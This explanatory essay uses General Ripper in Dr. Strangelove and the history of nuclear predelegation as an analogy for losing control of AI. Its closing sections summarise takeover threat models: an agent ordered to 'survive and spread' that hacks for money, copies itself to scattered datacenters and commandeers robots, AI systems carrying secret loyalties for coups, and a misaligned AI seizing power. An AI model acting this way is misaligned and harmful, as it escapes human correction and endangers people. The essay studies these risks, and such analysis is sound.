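# General Ripper in "Dr. Strangelove" and the rogue-commander problem in arguments about losing control of AI

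## What does General Ripper do, and what makes it possible?

In *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 black comedy that Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with Terry Southern and Peter George, an American air force general named Jack D. Ripper sends nuclear bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The president has not ordered the attack and does not want it. Ripper can launch it because the president once approved an emergency plan that lets an officer at Ripper's level order a nuclear strike if an enemy has wiped out Washington. Strategists and teachers of international relations have treated the plot as a serious puzzle about delegated power. A similar puzzle comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence, where people also hand over power for good reasons and may find that they cannot take it back.

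A rogue-commander problem arises when someone uses legitimately delegated power against the will of those who delegated it. It is a form of insider threat, the danger that a person with legitimate access will misuse it, as when a bank clerk empties the accounts. Ripper exercises his power through nuclear command and control, the people, rules and equipment through which leaders order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer reliably steer or stop an AI system. The loss is active if the system works against oversight, and passive if people hand over decisions until they cannot take them back.

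### Plan R

Ripper commands Burpelson Air Force Base and its wing of B-52 bombers, which is part of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the branch of the air force in charge of long-range nuclear bombers. To guard against a surprise attack, SAC keeps some of its B-52s in the air around the clock, two hours from their targets. But an attack could still have killed the president, who alone could order the bombers to strike, and a senator named Buford complained that the American deterrent therefore lacked credibility. Plan R was created in response. General Buck Turgidson, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explains that under the plan a "lower echelon commander may order nuclear retaliation after a sneak attack" if the attack has disrupted the normal chain of command.

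Princeton University's *Guide to Strategies in Dr. Strangelove* (2004), a handout for a game theory course, distinguishes two reasons a threat to retaliate may not be credible. The president might not want to carry it out, or he might be dead. Plan R addresses only the second problem. In principle, that makes both countries safer. If neither can escape retaliation by striking first, neither gains from doing so, and neither has to fear that the other will. Lindley (2009), in *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, a teaching guide by a political scientist, compares the arrangement to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. The government makes retaliation more likely by giving up some control over its own forces.

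Ripper sets the plan off with a telephone call to his executive officer, a British exchange officer named Lionel Mandrake. He falsely tells Mandrake that the country is in "a shooting war", that the news came over the Red Phone, and that he knows nothing more. He has Mandrake seal the base and transmit Plan R to the wing. He also has the air police collect every privately owned radio on the base, on the pretext that saboteurs might receive instructions through them.

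Ripper times his order deliberately, first checking that the bombers are holding at their fail-safe points, where they wait for a go code. Once they fly past those points on Plan R, they need no further order to attack.

One bomber crew, under Major Kong, does not believe the message at first. Kong suspects a joke, checks the code book and asks for confirmation. His bombardier wonders whether the order is a loyalty test. Kong answers that Ripper would never send Plan R unless the Russians had already hit Washington. The confirmation then comes from Burpelson, the base Ripper controls, and Kong sets course for his target.

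Next the crew switches its radio receivers to a device called the CRM-114 and sets a three-letter prefix, so that the aircraft can receive only messages that begin with those letters. The precaution is sensible, since the Soviets might otherwise broadcast a fake recall. But outside the aircraft only Ripper knows the prefix. Turgidson tells the president that the air force is transmitting every possible combination, about 17,000 of them, and will need two and a half days. Three letters give 26³ = 17,576 combinations, so the air force is trying about one every twelve seconds. The bombers are at least an hour from their targets. In an hour the air force can try fewer than 300 codes, which gives it less than a 2 percent chance of finding the right one.

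Ripper intends his single wing's attack to force the president into an all-out one. He calls SAC headquarters, announces that nobody can bring the planes back, and urges his superiors to send everything else in after them before the Soviets retaliate. His motive is a delusion that Communists are fluoridating the water to poison Americans' "precious bodily fluids", but his reasoning about the president's options is shrewd enough that Turgidson argues for the same all-out attack. President Muffley refuses and instead telephones the Soviet premier, offering him details of the bombers' targets, flight plans and defenses so that the Soviets can shoot the planes down.

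Meanwhile Mandrake has switched on one of the radios he was collecting and heard jazz. He realizes that there is no nuclear attack, because no station would be playing jazz during one. He tells Ripper, who locks him in the office. Army troops fight their way onto the base on the president's orders, and Ripper shoots himself, afraid that he would reveal the code under torture. On Ripper's notepad, Mandrake finds "Peace On Earth" and "Purity Of Essence" doodled over and over. The initials suggest that the code prefix is some arrangement of P, O and E, and it turns out to be OPE. After an argument with the colonel who has captured him, Mandrake makes his call from a pay phone, using coins from a Coca-Cola machine that the colonel shoots open.

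Thirty of the thirty-four bombers acknowledge the recall, and the Soviets shoot down three. The War Room wrongly counts the last one, Kong's, as shot down too. A missile has damaged his plane and knocked out its radios, including the CRM-114, so he cannot receive the recall code. The plane is also losing fuel, so he turns toward a nearer target than the two that Muffley has told the Soviets to defend. His bomb sets off the Doomsday Machine, an automatic Soviet system that will kill everyone on earth.

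### Five conditions

Without the jokes, Ripper's act depends on five things:

1. He has standing delegated authority. The plan was in force before the crisis, and he has no need to steal a weapon or forge the president's signature.
2. He alone certifies the trigger. Plan R applies only after a sneak attack, but the crews have nothing except his word that one has happened.
3. He has cut communications. The base cannot learn that the country is at peace, and Washington cannot reach the base.
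4. His subordinates obey in good faith. Kong's crew and the base guards all believe that they are defending their country.
5. He holds the recall, and he is willing to die to keep it.

Ripper invented very little of this. Princeton University says he "hijacked" elements of Plan R, and Lindley attributes the danger to how those elements combine. A plan that lets a lower commander retaliate and also shuts out false messages makes an order from the wrong commander almost impossible to reverse, even though each measure looks like a good idea on its own.

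Authority, the uncheckable trigger and honest obedience start the attack, while the silence and the secret prefix keep it going. The prefix matters more than the silence. Mandrake discovers the deception from a radio while there is still time to turn every bomber around, but he doesn't have the prefix he needs to recall them. By the last scenes, Ripper, the only man at Burpelson who wanted the war, is dead and SAC has the code, but one loyal crew is still carrying out the attack.

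A Princeton University guide also lists repairs, which match the conditions fairly well. The authority could rest with five commanders at different bases, any three of whom must agree. The go code could work only after some objective event, such as a high level of radiation in the United States. Crews could have to confirm the order with a different base from the one that sent it, which would have given Kong a true answer when he doubted the order. The Pentagon could hold an overriding recall code, and a crew whose CRM-114 had failed could have orders to turn back. Each of these changes makes retaliation less certain in a real war. A commander may be unable to find two colleagues alive, and the bomber with the broken radio may be the one the country needs. The guide concludes that there is "no truly ideal solution".

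### What the War Room learns

President Muffley opens the discussion by saying that he thought only he could order the use of nuclear weapons. Turgidson agrees, and adds that Ripper seems to have "exceeded his authority". Ripper did so in one respect, because Plan R required a sneak attack and he lied that there had been one, but everything after the lie followed the plan.

President Muffley assumes that the planes will turn back at their fail-safe points, but the go code has already sent them past. He asks why nobody has radioed them, and learns that blocking the radio is part of the attack plan. When he sends the army to fetch Ripper, General Turgidson warns him that defending a sealed base is standard procedure under condition red. Ripper has only made the procedure stricter, by telling his guards that the enemy may arrive in American uniforms and that they must fire on anyone who comes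 within 200 yards. The guards fire on the president's troops, and one guard, taking them for the enemy, remarks on how genuine their trucks look.

The president had approved the plan. Turgidson reminds him, "You approved it, sir," which contradicts Princeton University's description of him as unaware of it. Carnegie Council's *Ethics on Film* (2024) also interprets the scene as the abuse of a protocol that top government officials had agreed to years before. The planners had assumed that the president would be dead or out of reach whenever anyone used the plan, so it didn't require anyone to check whether he was.

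The planners relied on the officers' character. Muffley recalls that Turgidson, when he brought in his "human reliability tests", promised that nothing like this could happen. Turgidson thinks it unfair to "condemn a whole program because of a single slip up".

This is an almost reasonable defense of a personnel program but a hopeless one of Plan R, which fails if a single officer does. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that fifty commanders hold the authority and that excellent screening leaves each with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning out like Ripper. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. With the three-out-of-five rule, the probability that three or more of a given five are unfit is about one in a hundred million. But this figure overstates the rule's safety because it assumes that the honest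 commanders judge for themselves. Kong's crew was honest and still carried out Ripper's order. Ripper could get the other commanders' agreement without any accomplices if they took his word that Washington was gone.

### *Red Alert* and *Fail Safe*

The plot came from *Red Alert*, a 1958 novel by Peter George, a British air force officer who published it under the name Peter Bryant. By Lindley's account, George got the idea at an American airbase in England, when a passing bomber made a coffee cup fall and someone said that World War III would start that way. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on nuclear strategy, read the book on a flight, gave away about four dozen copies and reviewed it. Kubrick read the review and contacted George.

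In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) called the novel more careful than any nonfiction about how a war might begin. He did not take it as evidence about SAC, and supposed that George had made up the crucial details. He admired its focus on "the system rather than on personalities". He describes the general as "really sophisticated", a man who believes that war is coming anyway, on terms that will favor the Russians unless he forces his own country to move first. The film added the delusion about bodily fluids. The scheme works just as well for a general with a strategic argument as for one with a delusion, which suggests that testing commanders for madness would be the wrong safeguard, or at least an incomplete one.

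The story has a mad commander because the writers couldn't find another way to start the war. Kubrick and George spent an afternoon and evening with Schelling and two other nuclear theorists, trying to update the story for an age of missiles. "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started," Schelling recalled in an interview reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005). They concluded that it "couldn't happen unless there was somebody crazy in the Air Force". They also kept the bombers, because a war with missiles would have been over before anyone could argue about it in a War Room. Lindley reports that Schelling thought the film partly lost the book's theme of how hard it is to start a nuclear war.

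In Sidney Lumet's *Fail Safe*, also released in 1964, a computer fault starts the attack instead of a general like Ripper. The fault sends a group of American bombers an attack order that looks valid. One bomber gets through and destroys Moscow, and the president has New York bombed to keep the Soviets from retaliating. *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)*, an essay on technology, contrasts this malfunction with "the deliberate actions of a psychopath". It also notes that Lumet's well-trained pilots become an extension of the faulty machinery, because their rules forbid them to heed their families' pleas to turn around.

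In both stories, crews obey an order that nobody can take back. The order comes about differently in each, so different measures would have prevented it. Better computers would not have stopped Ripper, and Moscow would still have been destroyed if officers had been screened more carefully. A recall that crews would accept from the president might have helped in both films. In Ripper's case, it would have turned the bombers around well before a Soviet missile damaged Kong's radio.

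## Could a real officer have started a nuclear war alone?

When *Dr. Strangelove* opened in January 1964, a former deputy secretary of defense rejected its premise that an officer could order a nuclear strike without consulting the president. "Nothing, in fact, could be further from the truth," he said. Fifty years later, the journalist Eric Schlosser recalled such denials in a *New Yorker* essay reprinted by Common Dreams (2014). By then the government had released documents that contradicted them. President Eisenhower had given a few senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and that permission was still in force when the film opened.

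The documents don't fully support the film, though. Ripper has both the authority to order an attack and the physical means to get it carried out. In the real system, a few commanders had the authority, while a much larger number of crews held the weapons.

### The always/never dilemma

Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when properly ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without a proper order. Measures that serve one aim can harm the other. For example, a lock that keeps a thief from using a weapon also stops an honest crew that has lost contact with whoever holds the code. The political scientist Peter Feaver analyzed this always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons.

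Feaver contrasts two ways of running an arsenal. Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the decision to use the weapons and physical control of them. That makes unauthorized use unlikely, but it slows any response, and an enemy who kills the leaders may disable the whole force. Under delegative control, lower commanders have the weapons and the freedom to decide. They can retaliate even if the capital is destroyed, but little except their professionalism prevents them from using the weapons without orders. Narang, in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), objects that the contrast is too sharp, because every state must release its weapons from central control at some point in order to use them, and states differ in when they do it. President Muffley meant to release control only after an attack, but under Plan R Ripper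 could order a strike in peacetime.

Plan R is a case of predelegation, in which subordinates receive permission in advance to use weapons under stated conditions without a fresh order. Feaver and Geers explain why real governments found it attractive in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 comparison of nuclear and cyber weapons. Communications that could survive every conceivable attack would have been prohibitively expensive and perhaps impossible to build, whereas predelegation costs almost nothing. The legal line of succession was too slow, and few of the officials in it would have known how to manage a nuclear war. A Pentagon advisory board said in 1978 that if an attack came while the president was in Washington, he could either command his forces until it killed him or try to escape, but not both.

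### Who had the authority?

Eisenhower began in 1956 by allowing air defense forces to fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957, and in late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and SAC, according to the chronology in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Feaver and Geers count up to seven three- or four-star commanders who held such authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

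Their permission came with conditions. If Soviet strategic forces attacked, a commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as the survival of his command allowed. If he couldn't, the head of SAC had instructions to order an attack on Soviet territory. Commanders overseas had less freedom. According to the National Security Archive's notes on a later release, they could strike the forces attacking them, but could not automatically strike the Soviet Union unless the United States was also under attack. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) points out that a conventional attack on American forces would have been enough, such as an invasion of West Germany that overwhelmed the American troops there. The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or his successor.

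Eisenhower worried a good deal about who might use this permission. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that, in a discussion about custody of large weapons, he recalled the danger that "some military man, acting without civil restraint" might start a war. On another occasion he asked whether, if a submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, a commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his ships. An official answered that each commander would get separate instructions and that the president would approve every set, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State*.

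At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower objected to a draft of the instructions, saying that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the final text, and each would have to certify that he had shown it to nobody else. That December Eisenhower insisted that the commanders must not delegate their authority, even to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

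The permission therefore didn't cover a base commander like Ripper. Lindley's teaching guide to the film treats base commanders' authority as a historical fact to be explained, but these documents don't support that. It is still not entirely clear how far down the permission went. Blair, a nuclear analyst who had served in SAC, writes in *MAD Fiction* (2014), a review of Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, that successive presidents gave conditional launch authority to "senior and mid-grade generals and admirals", which sounds like more people than Eisenhower's six or seven. The government also withheld parts of the instructions when it released them.

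The real officer closest to Ripper was General Curtis LeMay, the head of SAC. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Robert Sprague, the commission's co-chair, objected that this was not national policy. "I don't care, it's my policy," LeMay replied, in the exchange Lindley reproduces. Eisenhower's instructions were for responding to attacks, so they would not have allowed the strike LeMay described. LeMay was also sane, and closer to the calculating general of *Red Alert* than to the film's Ripper.

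In January 1961, soon after President Kennedy took office, his aide McGeorge Bundy warned him that under this arrangement a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let the instructions stand. By Blair's account, he was reluctant to overrule a revered general, so he neither revoked Eisenhower's letters nor signed new ones. General Thomas Power, who ran SAC during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, had no doubt that he could send the go code if he lost contact with the president.

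In March 1964, two months after the film opened, President Johnson approved instructions that were "basically the same." During that year's campaign, he publicly denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

Eisenhower's instructions were better than Plan R in two ways. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to use every available means to find out whether an attack had really happened, and to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. But once a commander had established that communications were impossible, he could assume that an attack had occurred. In 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried about a related danger, that a commander might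 mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Bundy and McNamara were both describing officers who might act in good faith. An officer acting in bad faith would have had an easier time, since he could have claimed that he had tried to call.

By 1968 there was also a real plan, Project Furtherance, that closely resembled Plan R. If an attack killed the president or nobody could find him, the military was to carry out "a full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China. Feaver and Geers report that Johnson's advisers recommended changes that October. They wanted the response to depend on which country had attacked, and to be conventional if the attack was conventional.

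### Who had the ability?

A commander with predelegated authority needs everything required for a valid order, because he is supposed to act when nobody in Washington can help him. Feaver and Geers conclude that he can therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him. A lock whose code only the president held would defeat the purpose of predelegation. If the head of SAC had gone rogue, his crews would have had the same reason to believe him that Major Kong had to believe Ripper.

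The crews had no authority to use the weapons on their own, but they had the means. Schlosser found that in the winter of 1964, while the film was playing, "there was nothing to prevent" the crew of a bomber or a missile site from attacking the Soviet Union. Blair, who praised the accuracy of Schlosser's book but corrected twenty-five details in it, agrees about the missiles, which launch crews could fire without unlock codes until 1977.

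Schlosser uses "nothing" to mean no physical barrier, but there were plenty of rules. Under SAC's system, called positive control, bombers on alert turned back unless they received a go code, and crew members had to authenticate the order and then act together to carry it out. The Air Force made a film about these procedures in 1963 and 1964, *SAC Command Post*, apparently to rebut *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe*, but there is no evidence that it ever showed the film. Burr (2010) notes in *The Air Force versus Hollywood* that the film left out predelegation and passed over how far bomber crews could act on their own.

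Control was looser still in Europe, where the United States stored about three thousand nuclear weapons, few of them with locks. Members of Congress toured the bases in December 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew was alarmed to see German pilots sitting in German planes loaded with American atomic bombs, with only one American sentry with a rifle to stop them from taking off. Someone at such a base could have started a nuclear war without anyone's authorization.

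### Locks, pairs and screening

After the congressional tour, the Kennedy administration decided to fit the weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. The first models took a four-digit code, and two people each held half of it. Schlosser thinks these locks mostly added a delay, since a skilled technician could have opened a stolen weapon and unlocked it within a few hours. The more recent locks on the Air Force's hydrogen bombs take six digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

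Kennedy's order applied only to weapons assigned to NATO. For years the Air Force and the Navy fought off locks on the weapons they alone controlled. They argued that the code might not arrive in a war, and that the locks would give saboteurs a target. One general warned that knowledgeable enemy agents could use the locks to "dud" the entire force of Minuteman missiles. The objection is reasonable, because anything that lets a president disable a missile might let an enemy do it too. The Air Force also saw the locks as an insult to its officers.

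Schlosser dates the first coded switches on American missiles and bombers to the early 1970s, rather earlier than Blair's date for the Minuteman. The bombers' weapons had their own locks while in storage, but crews cleared these when they loaded the bombs for alert duty. They then relied on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay.

According to more than one of Schlosser's sources, the Air Force set the launch code at every Minuteman site to 00000000. The Air Force denies this, but it has an obvious interest in doing so, and Schlosser does not name his sources in the essay, so the claim remains unproven. If it is true, the Air Force installed the locks as ordered but left the missiles effectively unlocked. The dispute hardly matters for the world of *Dr. Strangelove*, because missile crews in 1964 had no code to enter.

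The Joint Chiefs preferred discipline to locks. The services adopted a two-person rule, which required at least two authorized people to take part in any critical act, and a Human Reliability Program to keep people with psychological or substance-abuse problems away from the weapons. Turgidson's "human reliability tests" in the film closely resemble the real program. Screening has had an uneven record since. In October 2013 the second-highest officer at US Strategic Command lost his post after an investigation into counterfeit casino chips, and days later the Air Force fired the general in charge of its long-range missiles over his drunken behavior on an official trip to Moscow. Neither man is known to have tried to misuse a weapon. But because the screening looks for instability, it would probably have passed a sober officer with LeMay's views on striking first.

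### What a second person costs

Some invented numbers illustrate what the military was objecting to. Suppose that seven commanders hold predelegated authority and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of going rogue while in the job. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is about 0.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for the fifty commanders imagined earlier. On these assumptions, Eisenhower's refusal to extend that authority to local commanders reduced the risk considerably.

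If each post required a second person, equally reliable and independent of the first, both would have to go rogue. The probability of that is 0.001², or one in a million, at any one post. Across seven posts, the risk would be about 0.0007 percent, a thousandth of the risk with one person at each. But if each person could be reached only 90 percent of the time in a war, a post that needs one person could act 90 percent of the time, while a post that needs two could act only 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Other posts couldn't easily act in its place, since an admiral in the Atlantic doesn't command SAC's bombers.

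The thousandfold improvement also depends on the second person's independence. If he is honest but would go along with a rogue commander one time in ten, out of trust or habit, the risk across the seven posts rises to about 0.07 percent, a hundred times the calculated risk. The force still loses just as much readiness.

The Minuteman force eases this trade-off by combining a delay with a veto. Each squadron has fifty missiles and five two-person launch crews. By Blair's account, a single crew can vote to launch all fifty, but the missiles don't leave until a timer of at least thirty minutes has run out, and any other surviving crew can veto the launch before then. In peacetime, any of the other four crews could stop a rogue crew. If a war had killed those four, the last crew could still fire, but an incoming missile could destroy the squadron during the half-hour wait.

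### Readiness over safety

Blair thinks that the balance between always and never was badly wrong throughout the Cold War. In his account, the demand for weapons that were ready to use at once "overrode concerns for their safety" because a small number of Soviet weapons could have killed the American leadership and cut its communications. American planners relied on predelegation and on launching missiles as soon as radars and satellites indicated an attack, before the enemy's warheads landed. The Soviets had the same weakness, but they refused to predelegate and later built a system to automate retaliation.

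SAC's planners built that second policy into the war plan. They assigned critical targets to land-based missiles that would have to launch on warning to survive, so a president who chose to wait would have lost the ability to hit those targets. They also refused to let civilian officials inspect the book of options the president was supposed to consult in an emergency. Blair concludes that these planners "became a rogue force". That stretches the word, since none of them ordered an attack and the president could still refuse to launch one. But without a madman or a false order, they had used the planning power the president delegated to them to narrow the president's choices.

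### The case for the Air Force

Sean Maloney, a Canadian military historian, thinks the film has done the officers of the period an injustice. His *Deconstructing Dr. Strangelove* (2020) compares the historical record with nuclear crisis films, in which the deterrent system repeatedly fails. According to the publisher's summary, "the system worked." In *From the Desk of Sean Maloney* (2020), an article for his publisher, he complains that the satire has acquired a "documentary sheen" among students too young to remember the Cold War. To check the film's accuracy, he climbed into B-52s of the period and worked through the steps a crew took to authenticate and carry out an order. He also went underground to ask missile officers whether a disaffected crew or an outside force could have taken over a launch center.

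In *Deconstructing Dr. Strangelove*, Maloney found that the bombers' fail-safe procedures were stricter than the films suggest, and that seizing a missile site was very unlikely to succeed. He thought LeMay and Power were demanding but neither unstable nor trigger-happy. The historian Hiroshi Kitamura, reviewing the book in The Strategy Bridge, admires the research but faults Maloney for crediting the absence of nuclear war to American professionalism without examining the Soviet side as carefully.

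Maloney and Schlosser disagree less than they seem to, because Maloney describes the procedures that crews followed, while Schlosser describes what would have stopped a crew that didn't follow them. Maloney's best evidence is that no unauthorized detonation of an American nuclear weapon occurred during the Cold War.

How much the absence of a rogue order proves depends on how many people could have given one. If seven commanders held predelegated authority from 1960 until 1976, when the government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of it, the record covers 7 × 16 = 112 commander-years. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above 3/*n*, or about 2.7 percent per commander per year here. The true rate was surely far lower, but the clean record alone can't show it. The record is much better evidence about the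 crews, because tens of thousands of people served in the nuclear force and none of them set off a weapon without orders. But their discipline would have been little protection against a false order from the head of SAC, since they would have had no reason to doubt it.

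## Who takes Ripper's place when the story is told about AI?

In a version of Ripper's story about AI, an AI system could be the commander whose word everyone accepts, or the crew that carries out a human commander's wishes. It could also replace officers whom a government is afraid to trust. Few people who write about AI mention Ripper by name, so matching their arguments to the five conditions that made his attack possible takes some interpretation.

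### The AI as commander

In his 2020 article *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines: Dr. Strangelove Redux?*, Johnson asks what would happen if states predelegated military force to machines. One fear he describes is that a machine without empathy would relentlessly pursue its preset goals, or goals of its own, with unintended results. He compares such a machine with the film's Doomsday Machine rather than with Ripper. The fear is older than his article, and he cites a 2016 paper on AI and strategy by Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne.

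A machine with launch authority would meet Ripper's first condition, standing permission to act. It would meet the second if it also judged from its own sensors whether an attack had begun, because nobody else would confirm the attack. It would resemble Ripper only if it struck to pursue a goal its owners had never meant to give it. If it struck because a sensor had failed, it would resemble the faulty computer in *Fail Safe*.

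Governments say they will not hand over this authority. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a Chinese statement quoted in Lin's 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Lin adds that "no serious proposal has emerged" to let a computer make the launch decision.

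In 2019 Adam Lowther and a co-author argued that the United States should consider an automated nuclear command system, so that it could still retaliate after a sneak attack. In the film, President Muffley approved Plan R for the same reason. O'Brien replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that an enemy would flood the system's sensors with false data before a war and destroy many of the sensors once the war began. He preferred cheaper precautions, such as letting the president's plane refuel in the air and sending submarines to sea with sealed instructions.

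Lin and other recent writers worry more about machines that advise. Lin imagines an automated chain that runs from satellites and radars to a confident recommendation to a national leader. A human is still "in the loop", but he knows only what the system has reported. This meets Ripper's second condition even though no authority has been delegated. In November 1979, a training tape in a working computer caused a false alarm in the American warning system. Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to use evidence from outside the data, as Mandrake did when he heard jazz on the radio.

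People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, even when other evidence contradicts it. Johnson notes that Army investigators attributed several incidents in the 2003 Iraq War, in which Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft, to this "automation bias." An advisory program can do harm even if no one fires. In a shorter version of his argument, written for the Modern War Institute, Johnson describes VRYAN, a Soviet program meant to warn of an American surprise attack. Its data were often biased, and its output increased the Kremlin's fear that the Americans were seeking the ability to strike first.

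In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), an American lieutenant general, considers automated launch authority "relatively easy to proscribe" and hidden influence much harder. He writes that the Air Force alone owns more than a hundred nuclear command, control and communications systems, and that countless ordinary military networks feed into such systems or could. A leader might never learn that an AI had shaped the intelligence in front of him. Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its formal nuclear decision-making, but he thinks its use in neighboring systems is almost certain.

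Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks that researchers have spent too much effort on machines that launch missiles. He argues that no leader would surrender the most important decision of his life to an AI or follow its advice against his own judgment. Armed forces also don't need AI for nuclear decisions. They want it for finding moving targets in conventional war, whereas nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions.

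Singer expects AI to make humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through an arms race that leaves everyone feeling less secure, through deception and misjudgment, and through weapons that leave leaders less time to think. He estimates that maneuverable hypersonic weapons cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. O'Brien had concluded the opposite about one of them, Russia's Avangard, because it flies a long route more slowly than a ballistic missile. Singer counts from when sensors detect the weapon, and its maneuvers can delay detection.

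Singer is probably right that leaders guard this power jealously. But Eisenhower guarded it too, and he still delegated some of it in advance because he might be dead when someone had to decide. His example shows that fear of losing the ability to retaliate can overcome a leader's reluctance to delegate. It doesn't show that a president would trust a machine, since Eisenhower chose a few officers whom he could instruct and replace. Singer's argument is weaker against Lin's automated chain, because a president who would never follow a machine against his own judgment may still base that judgment on the machine's output.

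### A human commander with an AI crew

An obedient AI might also carry out the orders of a human Ripper. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal that draws heavily on nuclear deterrence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that one person could cause a loss of control by unleashing a capable AI agent without safeguards. An early agent called ChaosGPT was instructed to cause harm but achieved nothing. Hendrycks and his coauthors imagine a far more capable agent ordered to "survive and spread". It could steal money by hacking, as North Korea does, and copy itself to scattered datacenters. It might then take over robots and use them to release biological weapons.

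This scenario resembles the end of the film, when Ripper is dead but his order is still in force, because the agent might be impossible to recall, even for the person who released it. But that person need not hold delegated power. If he had stolen the model, he would be closer to a terrorist with a stolen bomb. The scenario is a rogue-commander problem only when he is an insider, such as an engineer whose employer has given him access to the system.

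*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts with people who already hold power, including heads of state, military officers and executives of AI companies. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed many helpers, and some of them might refuse or talk. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. A leader could replace his staff with systems openly loyal to him. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that a government then deploys in good faith. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup.

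A secret loyalty is the closest of these to Ripper's scheme. The government would own the weapons and believe it commanded them, as Washington believed it commanded the bombers. But Ripper needed a false report of war because his men were loyal to their country, while the plotter would not have to deceive an AI crew, which could be loyal to him from the start.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related point in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there is often a limit to how inhumane those people are willing to be, which AI would remove. Amodei also fears for democracies, because AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around the safeguards that keep its army from turning on its own citizens. According to the news site The Decoder, his main concern about autonomous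 weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button".

*Dr. Strangelove* only partly supports this argument. All thirty-four bombers had human crews, but none refused the order on grounds of conscience. Kong's crew doubted the order, checked it and flew on. Human crews are a good check on openly monstrous orders but a poor one on false reports. A soldier can refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd because he can see the crowd, but Kong could not see whether Washington was still standing.

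The human plotter and the disobedient machine may not be separate dangers. In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a human coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from its users', to take power for itself. The plotter would have to trust his AI systems with the takeover, and he couldn't easily use other people to keep them in check. He might seize control as Ripper does, then lose it, like President Muffley, to forces that are supposed to obey him.

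### A supplier's veto

An AI that refuses certain orders would give some protection against a plotter, but whoever chooses which orders it refuses gains a kind of veto over the people who command it. Anthropic and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 fighting about this.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use, and on February 24 he gave Amodei three days to agree. He threatened both to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Anthropic refused. According to Security Management's *Anthropic Refusal*,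 Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger and the other Claude as essential. In March Hegseth applied the label, and the department ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days.

The Pentagon's spokesman said that it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Its complaint was about who decides. A senior official quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Pete Hegseth Is Demanding Anthropic Remove Its AI Safety Limits* said that legality was the Pentagon's responsibility "as the end user". Officials also feared losing Claude during an operation. According to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. If the company could do that, it would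 hold something like a permissive action link whose code the president didn't have.

Anthropic answered that the episode reflected a misunderstanding and that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'" Amodei said that the guardrails autonomous weapons need "don't exist today". The company had stated its limits openly in its contracts, whereas Ripper hid his intentions until the bombers could no longer be recalled.

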